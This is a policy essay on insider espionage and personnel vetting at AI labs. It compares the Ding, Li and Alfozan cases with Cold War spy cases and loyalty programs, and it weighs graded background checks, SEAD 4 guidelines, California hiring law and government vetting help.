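The FBI discovered James Fondren by chance. After retiring from the Air Force, he became a consultant whose only client was Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for Chinese intelligence. Kuo paid him $800 to $1,500 each for "opinion papers" on military matters. In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the Pentagon, regained his Top Secret clearance and kept writing for Kuo, now including classified material in some papers. In 2007, while investigating a defense engineer in California, the FBI found Kuo's name in an address book. It arrested Kuo at Fondren's house, which led agents to investigate Fondren. By then he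 had been writing for Kuo for about eleven years.

The arrangement would be easy to copy at an AI lab. A researcher who takes paid consulting calls about industry trends may not know who the client is or notice when the questions become specific. Kuo told a second source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, that his information was going to Taiwan.

The FBI's best way to catch people who steal secrets is to watch the foreign governments that buy them. This doesn't catch employees who copy files to start a company or impress a new employer, because they have no reason to contact a foreign government. Two of the three best-known cases at AI companies are of this kind.

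### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software to make graphics chips more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). He took secrets about those chips, Google's own AI chips and its networking hardware. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

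According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, while he was in China. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he did not mention the earlier ones.

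Google found those uploads only after learning, at the end of that month, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of an AI startup. Its security staff then searched his past network activity, about nineteen months after the first upload. They also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, so he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

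In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Chinese talent program. He wrote in it that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

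Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage verdicts. He found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding was trying to help the Chinese government at the time or knew that he would be, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and each count carried a maximum of ten years. On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. The sentence was short even after a full trial and conviction, which matters for any lab that counts on criminal law to deter its staff.

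### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, where he helped develop the Grok models. Most of what is publicly known about his case comes from the lawsuit xAI filed against him in August 2025, so these are a former employer's allegations. According to the complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and, in late July, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It also alleges that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. He resigned a few days later.

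xAI says that it discovered the copying about two weeks after his resignation, when it reviewed logs from its security software. It also says that Li admitted taking files at a meeting in mid-August, and that it later found material on his devices that he had not disclosed. In September 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI as well, and in February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

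If xAI's account is right, its monitoring worked far faster than Google's but still too slowly to stop the files from leaving. The warning signs xAI describes, a large stock sale and an imminent departure, are also common among AI engineers who steal nothing.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The third case is still before the courts, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He is a 35-year-old Saudi national whom OpenAI hired as an engineer in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

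On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the criminal complaint. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan, the man arrested, near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments.

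OpenAI did not confront him at once. Prosecutors allege that on October 5 cameras recorded him entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI arrested him on October 9. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not with theft or espionage.

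The government says Alfozan was in frequent contact in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in the kingdom. Prosecutors say that when asked when he would leave OpenAI, he replied that he would wait until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of parental leave. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) is based on his detention memo and includes OpenAI's statement that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

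The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first refused bail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever sum the court set, which Tse compared to a blank check. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释*, 2026), Alfozan's lawyer argued that he held a green card and was weeks away from American citizenship. If so, he was not a "foreign person" under US export law, which broadly means someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Access rules based on that category would not have covered him.

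On November 24 Tse changed course and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. A defense motion had quoted prosecutors as conceding that they had no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets or the speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not finished. The next day they asked the court to put him back in custody, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网.

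In later filings, the government says investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one involving foreign government representatives, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). OpenAI found the recorder within about two days of its installation. The newer allegation covers recordings made through September 2026, so if it is true, OpenAI had probably missed earlier recordings.

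### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the bug did not surprise them. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne, staff had taken security complaints to top executives and the board, and some became convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They complained mainly about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service.

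The shared repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, since a thief had to know where to look. AI agents have removed much of that protection because they can search all of it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defenses against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions were the program "doing its job". It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and OpenAI has partly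 changed the practices they described. Even so, the two accounts mostly agree, and both describe a company that had to tighten access after the fact.

### What would have stopped each case

The table below compares these cases with the wartime ones and lists the measure most likely to have prevented each loss or cut it short. "Pre-hire check" includes a proper decision about the check's findings. The last column is a judgment, and some entries are close calls. Hall's is the weakest, because his work required access to much of what he gave away.

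A pre-hire check ranks as the best safeguard in five of the thirteen cases, but in none of the three at AI companies. Ding's thefts began three years after Google hired him, and according to xAI, Li's alleged copying came at the end of his time there. Alfozan is the closest to an exception, since prosecutors date his contact with the Saudi royal to 2025, the year he was hired. A question about ties to foreign officials might have revealed the contact if it had already begun and he had answered truthfully. But three cases are very few, and companies are most likely to discover thefts that leave a log entry or a device behind. They would find it much harder to notice a patient spy of Fuchs's sort, someone who took the job in order to steal or simply remembered what he heard.

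| Case | Access | How long before discovery | What exposed it | Most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Bomb design and uranium separation | About eight years | Decoded Soviet cables, then his confession | Pre-hire check: the British had the key report and discounted it |
| Allan Nunn May | Canadian branch of the bomb project | Months | A defector's papers | Access limit, especially on uranium samples |
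| David Greenglass | Los Alamos machine shop | About five years | His courier's confession | Pre-hire check: his communist past was easy to find |
| Theodore Hall | Plutonium bomb research | About five years | Decoded Soviet cables | Access limit, but only in part |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton plants | He left before anyone suspected him | A later FBI investigation | Pre-hire check: eight years of his life were unaccounted for |
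| Walter Kendall Myers | State Department intelligence | About 30 years | An FBI search for a spy, then a sting | Pre-hire check: Cuba had recruited him before he got his clearance |
| Randy Jeffries | Classified testimony he was meant to destroy | Days or weeks | FBI watch on a Soviet office | Access limit: he had no clearance |
| Harold Nicholson | CIA operations and trainees' names | 16 months to the first warning | A routine polygraph, then his travel and finances | Monitoring |
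| James Fondren | Pentagon policy on China | About 11 years | An address book in another case | Pre-hire check on his return in 2001: his one client was a Chinese agent |
| Robert Hoffman | Submarine secrets he remembered | The FBI intervened before Russia got anything | His posts about a trip to Belarus, then a sting | Monitoring, which did stop it |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI chip systems | About 19 months | News of his startup, then old network logs | Monitoring |
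| Xuechen Li (alleged) | xAI's model development | Just over two weeks | A review of security logs | Monitoring that blocks a copy as well as recording it |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (alleged) | A conference room he had no right to enter | Two days for the device; probably longer for other recordings | Staff found the recorder | Access limit: a locked room |

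## Deciding which jobs need vetting and checking the candidates

A pre-hire check might stop a spy like Fuchs, but checking every honest candidate takes time and money, so an organization has to decide which jobs justify it. In its first years the Atomic Energy Commission had little choice, because the 1946 Act required an FBI investigation of anyone who would have access to restricted data, whether they designed weapons or poured concrete.

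### The atomic energy program investigates nearly everyone

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program in January 1947. By the end of that year the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full background investigations, according to the commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). Every commission employee went through one, whatever the job. According to the US National Archives' *Classification 116*, a guide to the bureau's files, the FBI also agreed to investigate the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and, at the commission's request, whole companies and their top officers. The caseload grew so large that in 1951 the FBI began lobbying to change the law.

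The commission refused very few people after all this work. Its Santa Fe office, which oversaw Los Alamos, sent in about 32,000 requests between mid-1950 and mid-1953. Over roughly the same period, officials put about 700 cases on hold because of damaging information. Only 56 reached a formal hearing, and by mid-1953 those hearings had produced 28 clearances and 18 refusals, or about one formal refusal for every 1,800 requests. The true number turned away must be higher, since some of those on hold probably gave up or took other work before a hearing.

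Political pressure extended the checks to people who would never see secret information. In 1949 Congress learned that Hans Freistadt, a physics student who openly belonged to the Communist Party, held a commission-funded fellowship for unclassified research. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1949) held hearings on whether the FBI should clear all applicants for these fellowships, and Congress then made the investigations compulsory. In *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950), the Columbia law professor Walter Gellhorn accepted that people with secret data needed screening but argued that the government gained nothing by testing the loyalty of scientists who did open research.

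The commission found ways to reduce the number of investigations it needed. On building sites, it finished the unclassified construction before starting the classified work, so fewer construction workers needed access. In 1949, the contractor building a test site on Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, put its workers through a cheaper approval until it could estimate which jobs would need full clearance. An AI lab can also reduce the number of investigations it needs by first limiting who can access its model weights.

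In April 1952, Congress transferred most investigations of contractors' employees from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring. The FBI continued to investigate the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff, candidates for the contractors' most sensitive posts and any case that suggested disloyalty. In the first year, the Santa Fe office sent about a third of its requests to the FBI. The other two thirds still led to background investigations, so the change mostly transferred the work rather than reducing it.

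Graded vetting, with lighter checks for less sensitive work, came gradually. When Wulf described the atomic program in the mid-1970s, its main clearance, called "Q", still gave access to every level of classified information and required an investigation covering fifteen years. The advantage was that employees could move to more secret work without another investigation. The Defense Department graded its clearances, so someone cleared for "secret" material needed a deeper check before seeing "top secret". The Energy Department, which inherited the bomb program, now has a lower "L" clearance as well. The Defense Department's investigators now charge other agencies more than $5,000 for a top-secret investigation but only a few hundred dollars for a secret one.

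Extensive checks on many people also create queues. The Energy Department had a backlog of about 135,000 clearance cases in 1988 and cut it to about 1,000 by June 1993, according to *Nuclear Security* (1993), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The auditors interviewed 20 contractor representatives, and none could recall or document significant problems from the delays. Such delays would probably be a problem for an AI lab recruiting someone with offers from two rivals, because those rivals, unlike a weapons contractor's competitors, may not have to wait in the same queue.

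### What the loyalty orders asked and what they found

Truman's 1947 loyalty order applied to the whole civilian executive branch, including people who inspected meat or sorted mail. Investigators searched the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence, the House Un-American Activities Committee and local police, then wrote to schools, former employers and references. If they found damaging information about a person's loyalty, they opened a full investigation.

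Some of the order's tests concerned conduct, such as spying, sabotage and leaking documents. The test that caused most of the trouble was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any group that the attorney general had listed as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Loyalty boards applying it asked about matters far removed from espionage. One board asked Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the federal employment service, whether she had written to the Red Cross to object to the separation of blood donations by race. She lost her job. In 1951 Truman made dismissal easier by changing the standard from reasonable grounds for believing a person disloyal to reasonable doubt about their loyalty.

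The government checked more than four million employees and applicants under the order. According to Wulf, 26,236 of these cases went to loyalty boards. When the program ended, the boards had cleared or were still considering 18,279 of them. Another 6,828 closed because the applicants withdrew, and the Army dealt with 569 under its own laws. The remaining 560 people, fewer than one in 7,000 of those checked, lost or were refused a job on loyalty grounds.

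The federal loyalty program does not seem to have discovered any spies. Seth Richardson, the Republican lawyer who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that after some three million checks the program had not found a single case of espionage. The program also cleared at least one person it should have worried about. In 1949 Richardson's board reinstated William Remington, a Commerce Department economist whom the courier Elizabeth Bentley had named as a source. A jury later convicted him of perjury for denying that he had given her information.

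The program has two fair defenses, but neither justifies questioning people who had nothing to give away. Moscow had told its American networks to stop work after Bentley went to the FBI in late 1945, so there were fewer active spies to find by 1947. Some communists must also have decided not to apply for federal jobs, and an unknown few of them might have spied.

Eisenhower's 1953 order widened vetting beyond loyalty. The administration then announced that it had removed large numbers of "security risks," and the public assumed they were communists. Wulf describes a Senate committee's finding that only a small percentage had been removed for disloyalty. Many of the others had ordinary personnel problems. Over the following years, agencies also dismissed thousands of gay men and lesbians on the theory that a foreign intelligence service could blackmail them. The Atomic Energy Commission's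 criteria treated gay employees as blackmail risks but did not mention married adulterers, who had as much to hide.

The case of Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector in New York, forced the government to decide which jobs were sensitive. His agency dismissed him under a 1953 executive order because of his association with an allegedly communist group, although he handled no secrets. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court held that the law behind the order allowed such dismissals only from jobs that affect national security. Truman's advisers had warned in the early 1950s that a national security test should cover only sensitive positions, but the drafters of the order ignored them.

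### Today's thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators now use the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in 2017. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Debt, for example, counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a divorce or a layoff and the applicant is paying it off. The adjudicator then weighs the whole person, including how long ago the events happened and how old the applicant was at the time. Any remaining doubt goes against the applicant, as it did in 1953.

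The table compares the guidelines with the older orders. The last column is a judgment based mainly on PERSEREC's 209 spies and the cases already described.

| SEAD 4 guidelines | In the 1947 and 1953 orders | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Advocating revolution; membership in listed groups | Would have flagged Fuchs and Greenglass, along with thousands of people who never spied. Today's version concentrates on violence and unlawful acts |
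| Foreign influence; foreign preference | Serving another government's interests | Common among spies who began after 1990, but nobody has measured how common it is among their honest colleagues |
| Financial considerations | Only as a source of pressure | Money was a leading motive, though most people in debt never steal anything |
| Outside activities | Not listed | Fits Fondren's consulting and Ding's startup |
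| Handling protected information; use of information technology | Deliberate leaks | Closest to the behavior an employer fears, but useless for a first job |
| Personal conduct; criminal conduct | Lies on forms; crimes; "notoriously disgraceful" conduct | A false or missing answer is a good reason to look further, as with Koval's eight lost years |
| Alcohol; drugs; psychological conditions | All three, in 1953 | Carelessness and unreliability more than spying |
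| Sexual behavior | "Sexual perversion", in 1953 | Very little, because coercion was rarely the main motive. Since 1995 agencies may not infer a risk from sexual orientation alone |

The newer list is better because it relies more on a person's actions and current ties. It still can't pick out spies, because their base rate, or share of the people being checked, is too low. About 37 of the known American spies who began spying between 1990 and 2015 held clearances, in a period when something like four million people did. Suppose half of those spies had serious debts, against one in twenty of everyone else with a clearance. A search for debt would then flag 18 spies and about 200,000 innocent people. Even if there were ten times as many spies as the FBI has found, the search would flag more than a thousand innocent people for each spy.

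A debt or a foreign business tie is a reason to ask the candidate about it, but it is very weak evidence by itself. A lab that rejected everyone with such a flag would lose many good people and exclude hardly any thieves. The lawyer Harold Green made a similar complaint in 1955. As Wulf relates it, nobody knew whether the greater risk was a model citizen who forgot to lock the safe or an alcoholic with a spotless security record.

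### Graded vetting at an AI lab

Most proposals for labs grade the check by the damage a person could do. Khawam and Schnabel, who write mainly about foreign staff, suggest three grades:

- Most employees need only a check of their immigration or citizenship status and a search of government restricted-party lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, need a review of their substantive contacts with certain countries. This covers regular travel, business or financial ties, and continuing contact with a government's agents.
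- The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards need a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a decision modeled on SEAD 4.

The draft standard for SL5 has five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The lab assigns a level to every position and reviews it each year. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone, even at the lowest level, to complete the Private SF-86. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than the government's old cycle of five or ten years. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth they must also give notice of travel.

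The two schemes differ on how strictly to vet ordinary employees. The stricter approach makes sense if a lab can't be sure what those employees can access, and OpenAI's shared code repository suggests that this is often the case. Thiergart and colleagues are also designing for a lab whose models can nearly automate AI research, and such a lab would be a more valuable target than most.

But thousands of detailed questionnaires are worth stealing. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including completed SF-86 forms. Those forms list relatives abroad, debts and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to approach. A lab that collects this information from its cooks and recruiters gains little and takes on a serious duty to protect it. Khawam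 and Schnabel's lighter bottom grade looks better for staff who are actually cut off from the secrets.

The level of vetting for a job should depend on its access, because job titles can mislead. Among Cold War spies, Greenglass was a machinist and Jeffries was a messenger. At a lab, the people with more access than their titles suggest include executive assistants who see calendars and board papers, technicians who service the servers, administrators who control everyone's passwords, and contractors.

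Researchers who know algorithmic secrets are the hardest to assign to a vetting grade. Khawam and Schnabel's top grade goes to people who could move the weights, but someone who knows how a lab trained its best model could reveal something as valuable in conversation. A lab could put the few dozen people who need the details of a breakthrough in the top grade, but that will not protect much if hundreds of others also know those details.

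Another difficulty is that a new hire may be ready to start before the checks are finished. Groves let people begin work in this situation. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for the unfinished checks. A lab could sensibly let a new researcher begin with published methods or small models and wait a few weeks before giving them access to sensitive work.

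### What a California employer may ask

A lab can't simply copy SEAD 4 into its hiring forms. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a candidate's character or way of life. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the candidate have a copy of the report. Khawam and Schnabel cite Senate Judiciary Committee testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

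One proposal is for Congress to override the procedures in California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. That would not be enough, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar rule. An employer who intends to reject someone even partly because of an outside firm's report must first give the person a copy and a summary of their rights. The federal law's exception for national security investigations covers only federal agencies. Congress would have to change both laws to let a lab act on a secret report from a private firm.

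Congress probably should not take away candidates' right to a copy of their background report. The copy lets them point out that the investigating firm has confused them with someone of the same name, or that the foreign company they supposedly run belongs to a cousin. Such errors are likely when investigators search Chinese or Arabic records using English spellings. California's background-check law, ICRAA, also lets the firm withhold the names of the people it interviewed, which protects references who speak candidly.

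Labs can partly avoid this problem by having their own staff write assessments, which carry fewer duties because the federal law covers reports from outside firms. This gives labs a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to employ their own counterintelligence staff. California still entitles candidates to copies of any public records the employer collects, unless they have waived that right. ICRAA's notice rule exempts employers who already suspect wrongdoing, which matters more for existing employees than for candidates.

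California's Labor Code has long forbidden employers from controlling their employees' political activities or affiliations, or influencing them by threatening dismissal. The aircraft maker Lockheed challenged the law in a case brought by workers it had fired, and the state's Supreme Court refused to strike it down in 1946. Questions like those the loyalty boards asked would therefore put a lab at risk of a lawsuit. A lab can ask whether a candidate has worked for a foreign government or promised to share research with one, but it shouldn't ask what the candidate thinks of that government or of the US government.

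California employers generally can't ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and disability law postpones most medical questions until then. The state restricts credit checks except for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would include much of a lab's technical staff. Since October 2025, state regulations have explicitly applied anti-discrimination law to automated hiring tools, so a lab is responsible for software that flags people with Chinese surnames more often than others.

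A lab can still verify degrees and past jobs, look for unexplained gaps, search court and company records, call references, and ask everyone in a given role the same questions about outside work, foreign funding and promises to other employers. These checks might have caught Koval or Fondren. They would have done little against Fuchs or Hall, because the employer could have learned about either man's politics only from a government file or a close friend.

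### Help from the government

Only the government can search intelligence files, and in June 2026 it offered to help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, which could include "assisting with personnel vetting". In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) had already proposed giving AI developers wider access to government vetting programs. This was part of a voluntary approach that they expected to improve security less than binding standards would.

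Khawam and Schnabel describe an arrangement in which the government would check a candidate against its own records, keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That recommendation could take into account a candidate's meeting with a known intelligence officer, which no private search would show. These checks would be most valuable for the few people in the top grade.

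The drawback is that the lab would have to act on a conclusion it couldn't examine, as American officials did with Britain's assurance about Fuchs. After a negative recommendation, the candidate would face an accusation that neither the candidate nor the lab could answer. William Greene's employer was in this position in 1953. Labs that accept such help should at least insist on knowing what kind of concern prompted a recommendation, such as money, family or direct contact with an intelligence service, and on giving the candidate a way to contest it.

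The 120 days ran out in early October, and by early December 2026 there was no public report that any agency had vetted a lab's staff under the memorandum. Some vetting might be secret, but labs should plan on doing without government vetting for now. Labs with classified contracts can sponsor employees for ordinary clearances, but only those who need classified information, nearly all of them citizens. This leaves out most of the staff who handle the company's own secrets.

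### The hours for a lab of 6,000

A rough calculation shows what grading saves. Suppose a lab has 6,000 employees and sorts them into three tiers. All the figures are assumptions, meant to be plausible for a company doing its own checks.

| Tier | Staff | Hours per person | Graded vetting | Top-tier check for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: identity, status, lists, degrees and past jobs | 4,500 | 2 | 9,000 hours | 270,000 hours |
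| Middle: also foreign contacts, outside work and reference calls | 1,200 | 12 | 14,400 hours | 72,000 hours |
| Top: also a full questionnaire, interviews and a written decision | 300 | 60 | 18,000 hours | 18,000 hours |
| Total | 6,000 | | 41,400 hours | 360,000 hours |

An investigator works about 1,800 hours a year, so the graded program needs 23 investigators for a year and the uniform one needs 200. If a lab instead spread the graded program's 41,400 hours evenly, everyone would get a check of just under seven hours, including the 300 people who could steal the weights.

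Grading also reduces the number of doubtful cases. If the deepest check put 2 percent of people on hold, about the rate at Santa Fe, the lab would face six difficult decisions by using it only for the top tier, compared with 120 by using it for the whole company. Lighter checks would also produce some doubtful cases, but probably fewer per person, since they turn up less.

The savings depend on people's access matching their tiers. If 1,800 people in the basic tier can read a shared code repository that contains real secrets, they belong in the middle tier, and moving them there raises the total by 18,000 hours, or 43 percent. Managers will also tend to ask for higher tiers than their teams need, because nobody blames a manager for too much vetting. Each move from the middle tier to the top adds 48 hours, so the lab should require a justification for it.

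Software could reduce the staff time that vetting takes. An official at the agency that runs most federal background checks said in June that it was using AI to make many tiny decisions and then bring them to a human. The agency says AI is cutting the checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The Pentagon is also turning to automated screening for the academics it funds, after its inspector general found that two employees were too few to vet 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, who led the clearance agency until September 2025, said such tools should support human analysts, who can assess context and intent (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

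If software cut the hours by 90%, giving all 6,000 employees the deepest check would take 36,000 hours, less than the graded program takes without the software. Saving labor would then no longer be much of a reason to grade the checks. But the lab would still have about 120 people on hold, nearly all of them honest, and 6,000 files of intimate information to protect.

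## Making exceptions for valuable people

Vetting will put on hold some people the organization badly wants. In 1943, Groves had to decide about one of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was already running Los Alamos on an interim clearance. Oppenheimer's file was bad by the standards of the time. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law were former communists, and until the spring of 1942 he had sent money for Spanish war relief through Communist Party channels.

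### Groves clears Oppenheimer

On June 29, 1943, Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash thought the Army could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, train a second-in-command who could take over, or call Oppenheimer to Washington and warn him that the government knew about his associations and would tolerate no leaks. He recommended the warning. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he reasoned that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and the honor that success would bring. Pash also wanted two trained agents to keep watch on Oppenheimer while serving as his bodyguards, supposedly against Axis violence.

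Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance verbally on July 15 and in writing on July 20, directing that it be issued "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer" because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

Groves later gave several reasons for employing Oppenheimer. One was the shortage of alternatives, which he described in a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025). Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, could have run the laboratory, but the uranium work would have collapsed without him. Groves had also read the original interview reports instead of relying on the security officers' conclusions, since the officers could not judge the significance of much of what they found. In 1947 he wrote to the secretary of war that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared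 Oppenheimer. Groves had concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal and that his value to the project justified employing him.

The arrangement ran into trouble within weeks. In late August, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for Soviet officials and people at the Berkeley laboratory, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend, Haakon Chevalier, lost his university post, though he probably never passed on any secrets. Groves kept Oppenheimer, and the bomb was ready two years later. The Soviet intelligence files that Vassiliev copied indicate that Soviet officers tried and failed to recruit Oppenheimer. Groves had not had to overrule anyone to clear the people who did spy at Los Alamos.

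The exception worked, but Groves thought the law should no longer allow it. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance that he would not clear him under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. He read the Act as ruling out anyone who might reasonably be presumed a danger, whether the chance was 5 percent or 10 percent, and said "I don't care how important the man is". The wartime rule weighed a person's risk against their usefulness, but as he understood it, the 1946 Act did not consider usefulness.

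A lab will almost certainly use the wartime rule, since it competes for a few hundred people. But Groves would have taken the blame for a late bomb as well as for a leak, so he had reason to take both seriously. A research manager at a lab, by contrast, gets most of the benefit from a brilliant hire and bears little of the loss if the model weights end up abroad.

Exceptions also spread beyond the people who first justify them. According to August 1943 minutes published by the National Security Archive, Los Alamos had set up a "vouching" system because so many essential people could not be properly cleared. Groves could still be strict when he did not need someone. In November 1946, while discussing whether to bring the German chemist Otto Hahn to the United States, he insisted that no foreign physicists have contact with the atomic program.

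### Operation Paperclip

Other parts of the military were eager to recruit German specialists. In the summer of 1945 the War Department started Project Overcast, a temporary scheme to bring over up to 350 of them to help defeat Japan. Hunt (1991) reports in *Secret Agenda*, the fullest critical history of the program, that Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, worried about importing people who had just been enemies. Japan surrendered before most of the specialists arrived, and the scheme continued under the name Paperclip.

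Operation Paperclip had two aims, to use German scientists for American research and to keep them from the Soviet Union. The second aim made the program much bigger. A telegram in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File* shows that in the summer of 1946 military planners proposed having up to 1,000 Germans in the country at a time, staying longer and bringing their families. The total brought over is usually given as about 1,600, which includes dependents in some accounts but not in others. The US National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* lists dossiers on more than 1,500 German and other foreign specialists who came under Paperclip and similar programs.

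President Truman approved the larger program on September 3, 1946, on the condition that it exclude anyone who had been a Nazi Party member and more than a nominal participant in its activities, or who had actively supported Nazism or militarism (*Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip*, nuremberg.media, 2021). Honors or positions that the regime had awarded purely for scientific work did not disqualify anyone, and someone who had joined the party to keep a job could pass.

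The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), a Pentagon office staffed by military intelligence officers, recruited the scientists and also had to apply the rule. American occupation authorities in Germany checked party records and wrote a security report on each person. The JIOA put the report in a dossier for the State and Justice Departments, which controlled immigration.

Samuel Klaus, a lawyer who represented the State Department on the JIOA's board, was the main obstacle. The military wanted him to approve visas for groups of scientists in advance, but he refused to do so without knowing who they were. He also objected to letting in committed Nazis under any procedure. The officers thought he was obstructing them and endangering national security. He was off the board before the end of 1947, and the JIOA continued its work without him.

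Captain Bosquet Wev, the Navy officer who directed the agency, argued his side openly within the government. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memo of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, collects his letters. In March 1948 he told the State Department that treating Nazi ties as significant amounted to "beating a dead Nazi horse" because communism was now the greater threat. In April he told his superiors that most German scientists had belonged to the party or an affiliate, nearly always because life under Hitler required it, and that delay might lose them to the Russians.

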